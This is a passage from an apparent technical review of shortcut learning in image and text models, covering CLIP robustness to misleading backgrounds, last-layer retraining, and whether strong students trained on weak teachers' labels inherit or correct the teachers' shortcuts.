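Pretraining method seems to matter less than size, at least when the images stay the same. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compared three ways of pretraining ViT-B backbones on the same ImageNet images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% after pretraining with labels, 84.7% after training to recognise altered copies of an image, and 82.5% after training to fill in hidden patches.

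### CLIP models on unusual backgrounds

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions from the web. They can classify a picture without fine-tuning (zero-shot) by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and choosing the closest. Two studies tested similar series of CLIP models on pictures with misleading backgrounds and reached different conclusions about the effect of model size.

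Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept one background on which a reference CLIP model did well and one on which its accuracy was more than 5 percentage points lower. Accuracy on polar bears, for example, was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The dataset has 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds and 5,926 with hard ones. Models tested on it choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

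Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models on three datasets, including UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars picture shows a city car or a country car pasted onto a city or country background, next to a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model has to identify the type of car without relying on the background or the object. The combinations of car, background and object types divide the pictures into eight groups.

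The table lists CLIP models pretrained on the same dataset, LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches into which the model divides an image.

| Backbone | CounterAnimal, hard backgrounds | Drop from easy backgrounds | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 67.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 48.8 |
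| ViT-g/14 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 70.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 78.4 |

On CounterAnimal, the accuracy drop roughly halves from the smallest model to the largest. On UrbanCars, the largest model is also the best, but ViT-H/14 does far worse than the next smaller and larger models. Other families are just as erratic. Sarridis and colleagues compared 11 sets of models in which only the size differed. Moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 cases and fell in 13. In the SigLIP 2 family, it fell from 82.4% for the base model to 34.4% for the next size up.

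A score of 34.4% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing, so that model misclassifies most cars in its worst group. Prompt wording could be part of the cause, because it determines how a zero-shot model separates city cars from country cars. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 different prompt templates, the rank correlation between size and UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

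The findings on model size conflict even less when only backgrounds are considered. In UrbanCars pictures where only the background is misleading, the rank correlation between size and accuracy is 0.49, close to the 0.52 for pictures with no misleading cues. It falls to 0.25 when only the nearby object is misleading and to 0.16 when both are. These correlations pool all the models, and the larger models often had more pretraining data, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of size. Still, they suggest that larger CLIP models cope better with misleading backgrounds, though not with every kind of cue.

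*From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true members of a class from pictures that merely contain something associated with it.

Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining data helped as much as a larger backbone. For ViT-L/14, going from 400 million LAION pairs to 2 billion lowered the CounterAnimal drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. DataComp-1B has fewer pairs than LAION-2B but is filtered by how well the caption matches the picture. Switching to it lowered the drop to 9.4 points, a slightly bigger improvement than replacing ViT-L/14 with ViT-bigG/14 on LAION-2B. For the smaller ViT-B/16, switching from LAION-2B to DataComp-1B lowered the drop from 20.0 to 16.1 points.

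Sarridis and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of data predicts robustness better than model size does, with a correlation of 0.41 between the amount of data and the UrbanCars score. But their collections range from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and models at the bottom of that range barely work, with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' smallest collection had 400 million pairs, and beyond that size more of the same data may add little.

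The 2026 study has mixed evidence on filtering. Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars to curation, but the two averages they compare come from different architectures. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is not, are the same size and come from the same web crawl. Models pretrained on them both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, though these averages also mix architectures. On CelebA, DataComp-1B leads by 81.1% to 52.7%.

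Models trained on ImageNet labels have smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal than most CLIP models. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 loses 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same backbone lose 14 to 21. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models learn shortcuts of their own from web data. But they chose the backgrounds based on a CLIP model's failures, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage, so the comparison can't show which kind of pretraining makes models less reliant on shortcuts in general. The test is more useful for comparing CLIP models with one another.

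The drop on CounterAnimal may also have causes other than backgrounds, so the background effect in the best models may be smaller than the drop suggests. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal before classifying it, and the drop for two strong CLIP models stayed at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the frame and confusion between similar species.

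### Missing from the features or ignored by the classifier

A model may fail on images with misleading backgrounds because its features contain too little information about the object, or because its final classifier gives the background more weight even when the features contain enough.

Suppose a picture has two features. One is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the other is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A classifier trained on biased data might weight the bird by 1 and the background by 3. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier labels it a landbird. If researchers keep the features and train a new classifier on data where birds and backgrounds are unrelated, the background's weight should fall to about 0, and the same picture scores about +1. If the bird feature is missing, no choice of weights can raise accuracy on the worst group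 above chance.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR). The method trains a model on the biased data as usual, then replaces its final classifier with one fit on a small held-out set with equally many pictures from every group. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Only the classifier was refit, so the features learned from the biased data already held most of the information the model needed.

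Refitting lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue for most pictures. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this without refitting, by testing models on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet.

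| Waterbirds training pictures | Normal test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Matches 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The model that never saw a counterexample in training did worse than guessing on its worst group of normal pictures, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the other models did. So it fails on normal pictures because it relies on the background, not because it can't recognise birds.

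ImageNet pretraining could have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran a second test without pretraining. Each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half, an easy shortcut, and a harder item in the bottom half that determined the label. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a refitted classifier recovered the harder item almost perfectly. When the digit always matched and the harder item was a photograph of a car or truck, the network had not learned the item well enough for a refitted classifier to recover it. A network can therefore fail to learn the real feature, but in this test that happened only when the shortcut was perfect and the real feature was much harder to learn.

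The refit also helps explain why size matters. Rammohan and colleagues applied it to frozen DINOv2 backbones, so only the data for the final classifier changed. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, or worst-class accuracy for Animals. The two Spawrious sets contain generated pictures of dogs, and the last two contain photographs.

| Test set | Smallest, ordinary | Smallest, refitted | Largest, ordinary | Largest, refitted |
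|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 73.9 |
| Animals | 63.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Cat vs. Dog | 56.0 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 74.2 |

On Waterbirds, the refit shrinks the largest model's lead over the small model from 20 points to 6. About 70% of that lead therefore came from how the final classifier weighted the features, and the rest from features that the small model lacks. On Cat vs. Dog, the refit helps neither model, and the lead stays at about 20 points. On the harder Spawrious set, it helps both, but the lead is still 24 points. A larger backbone therefore seems to help on Waterbirds mostly because its bird features are easier for the classifier to find in biased data, and on the other two sets because its features are better.

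A poor score after refitting is harder to interpret than a good one. The balanced set may be too small or lack the backgrounds that appear at test time, or the features may contain the object in a form that a weighted sum can't separate from the background. This last problem seems to affect the harder Spawrious set. When Rammohan and colleagues cropped out the dogs' surroundings, keeping only the regions that the smallest model attends to most, that model's worst-group accuracy with ordinary training rose from 25.0% to 58.1%, compared with 49.9% after refitting.

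Larger models extract more from each part of a picture, but smaller ones can unexpectedly be better at focusing on the object. In DINOv2, the smallest model places 74.5% of its final-layer attention inside the box around the object in ImageNet pictures, and the largest places 67.6%. Rammohan and colleagues used the smallest model to choose the crops and the largest to compute the features. This scored 95.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 92.8% for the largest model on whole pictures. On Animals, the crops lowered the score from 75.9% to 70.8%.

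CLIP models also encode more information about birds than their zero-shot scores suggest. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024), a CLIP vision transformer scored 35.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds zero-shot, 72.3% with a classifier trained on the biased data, and 85.7% after the classifier was refit on balanced data. For a CLIP ResNet, the scores were 36.1%, 61.4% and 80.4%. The zero-shot scores are so low partly because the text prompts act as the final classifier and aren't fitted to this task.

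Model size can matter little when a model's features are less sensitive to backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adapted CLIP models to reduce this sensitivity, then tested them on the version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples in training. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for ViT-B/16 and 94.0% for the much larger ViT-H/14.

Refitting the last layer doesn't remove the shortcut from the features, so the shortcut may return. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined DFR on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious cues.

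Whether a model's reliance on backgrounds comes from its features or from how it weights them matters for training on weak labels. In their experiments on Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, Liu and colleagues froze the backbones of both teacher and student, so a biased teacher could change how its student weighted the features but could not remove information about the object from them.

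## The case that the strong student inherits the shortcut

A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because they cancel out over many examples. Mistakes caused by a shortcut don't cancel out, because they occur on the same kind of input and are always wrong in the same way. Together they form a rule, which a strong student is good at learning.

### Scattered errors and errors that follow a rule

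Suppose a dataset has 25 inputs of the same kind, all with the same correct label, and the teacher mislabels each one independently with probability 25%. A student that learned from only one of these labels would be wrong 25% of the time. A student that learned the majority label would be wrong about 0.3% of the time, and more data would lower that further. But if the teacher mislabels each input with probability 99.6%, the majority label is almost always wrong, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

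A single set of weak labels can contain both kinds of error. For example, a teacher might label 10,000 sentence pairs "entailment" or "non-entailment" with BERT-tiny's error rates on HANS, which were 0.2% on the consistent pairs and 99.6% on the counterexamples. HANS has no pairs with low overlap, so the 5% error rate used here for those is an assumption.

| Group | Pairs | Teacher's error rate | Wrong weak labels |
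|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | 4,500 | 0.2% | 9 |
| High overlap, non-entailment (counterexamples) | 500 | 99.6% | 498 |
| Low overlap, non-entailment | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 7.6% | 757 |

The weak labels are 92.4% accurate, but 498 of the 500 counterexamples have the wrong label. The teacher labels 4,989 of the 5,000 high-overlap pairs as entailments and the other 11 as non-entailments, but 9 of those 11 are really entailments. The student therefore gets only two correctly labelled counterexamples to the overlap rule, mixed in with nine errors that look just like them.

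The next table shows how many of the 10,000 labels a student would match if it applied the overlap rule, and how many it would match if it had learned the real relation between the sentences.

| Labels used for training | Overlap rule | Real relation |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Weak labels with 757 errors scattered at random | 8,819 | 9,243 |
| Weak labels from the teacher above | 9,739 | 9,243 |

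When the errors in the weak labels are scattered, the real relation still fits the labels better than the overlap rule does, by 424 pairs. When the same number of errors is concentrated on the counterexamples, the overlap rule fits better by 496 pairs. The two students give different answers only on the 500 counterexamples, so only those labels affect which student fits better. The overlap rule therefore fits better whenever the teacher gets more than half of the counterexamples wrong, regardless of the assumed 5%.

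Anyone who checks the teacher's errors by class would miss this. The teacher gets 748 of the 5,500 non-entailments wrong, or 13.6%, but that is an average of a 99.6% error rate on the counterexamples and a 5% error rate on the rest. It labels only two of the 500 counterexamples correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the class, it would label 432 of them correctly, enough for a student to learn the real relation.

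Overall label accuracy is also a poor warning of shortcut reliance. If the teacher had the HANS error rates of the same researchers' BERT-base (1.9% on consistent pairs and 73.3% on counterexamples), the weak labels would be 93.0% accurate. That is only about half a point higher, although this teacher would label more than 130 counterexamples correctly instead of two.

All of these rates come from the HANS templates, so they may not carry over to pairs that people wrote. A small model could use its negation shortcut to label many of MNLI's own counterexamples correctly, which would lower the 99.6%.

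Teachers also differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT correctly labelled 16% of the counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule, 4% for the subsequence rule and 16% for the constituent rule. If the teacher were one of the 100 BERT-base copies that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, the overlap rule would nearly always fit the weak labels on the lexical overlap counterexamples better than the real relation would. The exceptions would be the best copies, which labelled up to 55% of those counterexamples correctly.

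How closely students fit their teachers' labels is a separate question. Burns and colleagues measured how often students repeat their teachers' mistakes. The overlap rule has an advantage of 5 percentage points here because counterexamples make up 5% of the pairs. In MNLI, where they make up under 0.2%, the advantage would be about 0.2 points.

### Why more weak labels may not help

Two theoretical papers from 2026 show in simplified settings that a student's error can stay high no matter how much data it gets. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies a teacher that learns from labelled data and a student that learns to match the teacher's numerical outputs on new inputs. Both models use kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve with a penalty against extreme ones. The teacher's penalty is fixed and makes its predictions too flat, while the student can use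 any penalty.

Suppose there is one feature, its correct weight is 1, and the teacher's penalty is as strong as the feature's signal in the data, so the teacher learns a weight of 0.5. A student that matches the teacher on unlimited inputs also learns 0.5, and a penalty of its own could only lower that. Its squared error in the weight is therefore at least 0.25, however much data it has. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove the general version by constructing a family of problems where the matching student's error stays above a constant, whatever its penalty and sample size.

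They propose using the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead of to supply the answers. In the one-feature case, the student starts at 0 and its error is 1. The teacher estimates half of that, so the student moves to 0.5. The remaining error is 0.5, the teacher estimates 0.25, and the student moves to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. For the same family of problems, they prove that this procedure reduces the error as fast as any method can. In simulations with small neural networks, where the teacher had only two hidden units, the student trained to match the teacher again stopped improving, while the student trained on the teacher's error estimates did not.

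Their assumptions differ from weak-to-strong training on shortcuts in several ways:

- The teacher's bias is that it smooths too much, not that it relies on a misleading cue.
- In the proof, both models use the same kernel, so the student has no better features than the teacher. A strong student's main advantage is missing.
- The correction needs gold labels to measure the student's errors. In weak-to-strong training, only the teacher's own small training set has them.

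The correction might not work on a severe shortcut either. If the teacher has no feature that separates counterexamples from other pairs, it cannot estimate the student's errors on them, so those errors remain.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse a student whose features differ from its teacher's. Both models are linear, so each predicts a weighted sum of fixed features, and both learn from one example at a time in a single pass through the data. A model trained this way learns the strongest patterns in its features first and the weak ones later or never. Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the student's error with three parts:

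- **The teacher's errors.** In the patterns that the student has learned, these carry over one-to-one. In the patterns it has not learned, the bound shrinks them by a factor that depends on a number δ below one half. At δ = 0.1, they count for 4% as much.
- **The student's own training error.** This falls towards zero as the number of weak labels grows.
- **The teacher's blind spots.** These are parts of the correct answer that the teacher's features cannot represent. If the student's features can represent them, training on the teacher's labels still leaves the student without them, even with unlimited data.

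Suppose the correct answer is the sum of two unrelated features, each with weight 1, and the teacher has only one of them. Wu and colleagues measure error as half the average squared difference from the correct answer, so the teacher's error is at best 0.5. A student that has both features could reach an error of 0 if trained on gold labels. Trained on the teacher's labels, it also ends at 0.5, because those labels carry no information about the feature the teacher lacks.

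Wu and colleagues also prove that a student with enough weak labels does better than its teacher, but only under two assumptions. The features of both models must be able to represent the whole correct answer, which rules out blind spots, and the answer must depend on only a few strong patterns. The student then does better by leaving out the teacher's random errors in the other patterns. With more training, the student learns more patterns and picks up the teacher's errors in them, so it does best when training stops partway.

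Some teachers that rely on a shortcut have a blind spot, and others don't. The ResNet-50 models that Kirichenko and colleagues refitted on Waterbirds relied on the background but could still detect the bird. BERT-tiny, however, may well lack the grammar it would need for HANS. Wu and colleagues also test the student on the same kind of data it was trained on, so their bound is on average error. A student could meet it while doing badly on rare examples where the shortcut fails.

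### Teachers that label unfamiliar data

In practice, a teacher may have to label data unlike the data it was trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this with image and text models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a weak teacher on data from one source and had it label data from another. They then trained the strong student on those labels and tested it on more data from the second source.

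For images, the teacher was AlexNet, a small network from 2012, and the student was a vision transformer pretrained without labels. Its backbone stayed frozen, so only the final classifier learned from the weak labels. The image tasks were to recognise animals in photos from cameras in new locations (iWildCam), tumours in tissue scans from another hospital (Camelyon17) and land use in satellite images from another period (FMoW). For text, the tasks were to predict ratings by new Amazon reviewers and to answer US medical exam questions with a teacher trained on Indian ones. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Three teachers" refers to the proposed remedy, and the last column shows results for the strong model trained on gold labels.

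| Task | Weak teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, three teachers | Strong model, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Amazon reviews (Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B) | 66.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Medical exams (Qwen2.5-0.5B to Meditron-70B) | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 36.4 |

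Without a distribution shift, the student trained by one teacher closed about 12 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and the strong model trained on gold labels. With a shift, it closed 3 of 51 points on iWildCam and 1 of 31 on Camelyon17, and it did slightly worse than its teacher on FMoW. It did better than its teacher on both text tasks.

Jeon and colleagues base their claim that students often do worse than their teachers mostly on another test, which applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and frost, to ImageNet pictures. Averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19. It did worse on 6 when the researchers used AlexNet as released, and on 14 when they first retrained its classifier from new starting weights.

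In the version with retraining, no student scored more than 2 points below its teacher. The largest drop was on glass blur, where the teacher scored 9.6%, the student 7.8% and the strong model trained on gold labels 31.8%. Training on the weak labels therefore left the student only slightly worse than its teacher, but far below what it could have reached.

These results are consistent with inheritance but don't test it directly. No one deliberately added a shortcut to the data, and a teacher can fail on blurred pictures because the blur hides the object. The teachers may have relied on cues specific to the original cameras or hospitals, but low accuracy alone cannot confirm that.

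### Weighting several teachers

Their remedy, RAVEN, starts from the observation that weak models trained from different random seeds can be about equally accurate on familiar data and still differ widely on unfamiliar data, as the 100 copies of BERT-base did on HANS. RAVEN trains several such teachers and has the student learn how much weight to give each one. It has two stages:

1. The student trains only on examples that all the teachers label the same way, with equal weight on each teacher.
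2. The student trains on all the examples, and each update changes both its own classifier and the weights on the teachers. The weights shift towards teachers whose labels agree with the student's current predictions.

Even without gold labels, the student usually ended up giving the most weight to the teacher that was best on the new data. Average accuracy over the three shifted image tasks was 46.8% with one teacher, 49.7% with three equally weighted teachers and 52.0% with RAVEN. Combining three teachers with equal weights therefore accounts for about 56% of RAVEN's gain over a single teacher.

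Jeon and colleagues explain the choice of the best teacher by assuming that the combined labels mostly resemble that teacher's. Choosing the best teacher would not help if every teacher relied on the same shortcut. In the example of 10,000 pairs, three teachers with BERT-tiny's error rates would all give the same wrong label to more than 490 of the 500 counterexamples. RAVEN would treat these as easy examples and train the student on them first. Varying the seed is more useful for a model like BERT-base than for the smallest BERTs, whose HANS scores barely change with the seed.

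### Shortcuts that reach the student through the data

A student can also pick up a shortcut when its teacher has none. In Waterbirds, even when every label is correct, the background matches 95% of them, so a student can fit nearly all the labels without using any features of the bird. The shortcut then comes from the choice of pictures, not the teacher's mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that work on weak-to-strong training has generally assumed clean data, but in practice both the teacher and the unlabelled data often carry spurious correlations.

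The evidence that a strong student inherits the shortcut comes from ordinary knowledge distillation. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) started with large teachers that hardly relied on the shortcut. They had trained these teachers with group DRO, which focuses on the group with the highest loss and requires a shortcut label for each example. They then trained smaller students on the same biased datasets without the shortcut labels.

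Lee and Lee distilled in two ways. In one, the student's loss was half based on the dataset's gold labels and half on the teacher's output probabilities. The other used only the teacher's outputs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The shortcut is negation words in MNLI and mentions of a demographic group in CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
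|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student without a teacher | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, gold labels and teacher | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student, teacher only | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |

The student trained on both gold labels and the teacher's probabilities fell 23 points below its teacher on Waterbirds and 29 points below on CelebA. Students did worse with the gold labels than with the teacher alone, because the loss on gold labels rewards fitting the majority of pictures by any means, including the background. The teacher's probabilities seem to give a better signal about which features matter.

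In weak-to-strong training the student gets no gold labels, so the bottom row is the closer comparison. In that row, the student lost 5 or 6 points of worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets. The 28-point loss on MNLI is harder to attribute to the shortcut, because the student's average accuracy was also low, at 57.3% against the teacher's 80.3%. By this measure, a student with a reliable teacher does pick up the shortcut from the data alone, but the effect is modest.

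Lee and Lee also kept the teacher the same and changed the training pictures. They copied the teacher's final classifier into the student and trained the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's features. Worst-group accuracy was 71.4% with the biased Waterbirds pictures. It rose to 82.1% with ImageNet pictures, which have no planted link between birds and backgrounds, even though the student never trained on a Waterbirds picture. This supports the idea that the data carried part of the shortcut. On CelebA, switching to ImageNet pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because ImageNet has too few close-ups of faces to teach a student about hair. When they kept the biased Waterbirds pictures but gave 50 times the weight to those that an ordinary small model had misclassified, worst-group accuracy rose to 87.5%.

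Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, ran a broader test with two families of text models and two of image models, each in several sizes. They compared ordinary training with eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, and measured the gap between each model's accuracy on ordinary test data and its accuracy on challenge sets or the group it did worst on. Smaller students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers, even when they matched the teacher's answers well on ordinary data.

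A larger teacher did not reliably help. With ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a base-sized one widened the gap for a tiny student from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students closer in size to their teachers inherited more of their resistance to shortcuts.

Cheng and colleagues also compared students with copies of the same small models trained without a teacher. The teacher improved accuracy on ordinary data but changed it by at most about a point, in either direction, on the text challenge sets. Much of the student's reliance on the shortcut therefore seems to come from the data and the student itself rather than from the teacher. On some challenge examples, though, students were right where their teachers were wrong.

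These results are limited in how far they apply to weak-to-strong training because the student in distillation is the smaller model. Small models tend to rely more on shortcuts, at least in the fine-tuning studies of word overlap, so the student's bias may come from its size as much as from its data. A strong student trained on the same pictures may already have features that make the bird easier to learn, and so may rely less on the background.

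But distillation is also a milder test in one respect, because a large debiased teacher labels most counterexamples correctly, so its labels still contain evidence against the shortcut. A weak teacher that relies on the shortcut mislabels the few counterexamples in the data, removing evidence a better student could have used.

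## The case that the strong student corrects the shortcut

A strong student may already have learned the features a task requires during pretraining. The weak labels then only have to indicate which features to use, and labels with many mistakes can still do that. In that case, fine-tuning tends towards the solution closest to what pretraining produced, even if the teacher's shortcut fits the weak labels slightly better.

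Experiments by Warstadt and colleagues support part of this argument. RoBERTa-base partly followed the linguistic rule even when its fine-tuning data had no counterexamples and the labels fitted the rule and the surface cue equally well. A biased teacher's labels, however, favour the cue, so the student's preference for the real relation has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

### How much of the gap students recover

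The claim that students can outdo their teachers in this way comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used base models (pretrained but not yet fine-tuned) from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. The weakest teachers were roughly at the level of GPT-2, and the strongest student was GPT-4.

For text, they converted 22 public datasets into two-way classification tasks with balanced classes, so guessing scores 50%. The teacher trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student, giving probabilities instead of single answers. Each model trained for two epochs. Another copy of the strong model, fine-tuned on gold labels, provided a ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

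share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 text tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
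| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues summarise the text result as GPT-4 recovering about half the performance gap with a GPT-2-level teacher, but the median recovery with the smallest teacher was about 25%. Larger students clearly recovered more only on the text tasks. On chess, they recovered less from the same teacher.

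Results on the text tasks may overstate how well the method works because the pretraining text probably contains similar questions with their answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and they checked for it with strong image models that had never trained on labels. The teacher, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A vision transformer reached 64.2% when its final classifier learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from gold labels, so AlexNet's labels recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the gold-label accuracy. Jeon and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet without distribution shift.

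Two further experiments suggest that strong models often have the required knowledge before fine-tuning. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well as fine-tuned ones on many of the seven text tasks. In the other experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on gold labels for easy examples only, and the large models often did well on the whole test set of the text tasks. A student is in a similar position when its teacher labels the majority group correctly but gives no useful labels for the counterexamples. On chess, however, models trained on easy puzzles did about as well on hard ones as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

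### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for sticking to its own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability for label 1 on input x, w(x) is the teacher's, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold varies by batch so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1, which suits tasks with balanced classes.

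The two terms are equivalent to a single target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the input is a counterexample to the overlap rule, so "entailment" (label 1) is wrong, and the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.9. If the student currently gives it 0.4, plain fine-tuning pulls the student up towards 0.9. With α at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is instead 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, which pulls the student towards the correct label of 0. But if the student currently gives it 0.6, the target becomes 0.225 + 0.75 = 0.975, which is further from the correct label than the teacher's 0.9.

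The loss amplifies whichever answer the student already favours. Because α starts at 0, the student at first trains almost entirely on the teacher's labels, so the extra term helps on counterexamples only if the student still favours the correct answer when the term takes effect.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the loss on open models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as teacher and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as student. The loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The curves in the original study also show little effect for models this close in size.

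### PAWS and adversarial NLI among the 22 tasks

Two of the 22 text tasks, PAWS and the second round of Adversarial NLI, consist largely of examples on which shortcuts fail. For the Adversarial NLI task, people wrote hypotheses to fool a trained model. Burns and colleagues replaced dataset names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality, so readers can't identify the results for these two tasks.

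EleutherAI's replication partly fills the gap. It used the same 22 datasets and a few additions, and the student beat its teacher on all but three ethics datasets and one elementary science dataset. On those four, all the models were already close to perfect. The student therefore did better than its teacher on both PAWS and Adversarial NLI.

This is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems, because the teacher fine-tunes on gold labels from PAWS itself. Word overlap barely predicts the label there, so fine-tuning does little to teach the overlap rule, and the teacher's mistakes probably come from difficult grammar. A direct test would fine-tune the teacher on the Quora questions or on MNLI, train the student on the teacher's labels for more data of the same kind, and test both models on PAWS or HANS. None of the 22 tasks does this, because each takes its test data from the same dataset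 as its training data.

### How often students repeat their teachers' errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their teachers on test data. If a teacher is right on 70% of inputs, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly those 70%. A student that agrees on 80% must be repeating at least a third of its teacher's errors, because at most 70 of those 80 points can come from the teacher's correct answers.

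With plain fine-tuning on text, chess and preference prediction, students' agreement with their teachers was consistently high and often noticeably above the teachers' accuracy, so students do copy some errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly because students repeated fewer of the errors. In a few cases agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on a task with two possible answers means the student repeated fewer than half of its teacher's errors.

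The finding that most favours the corrective view is that larger students agreed less often with their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data.

How long the student trains also matters. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share recovered on text tasks by about 15 percentage points over the end of training, and by about 10 points over stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. Finding that peak requires gold labels, so these figures measure the loss but don't show how to avoid it in practice.

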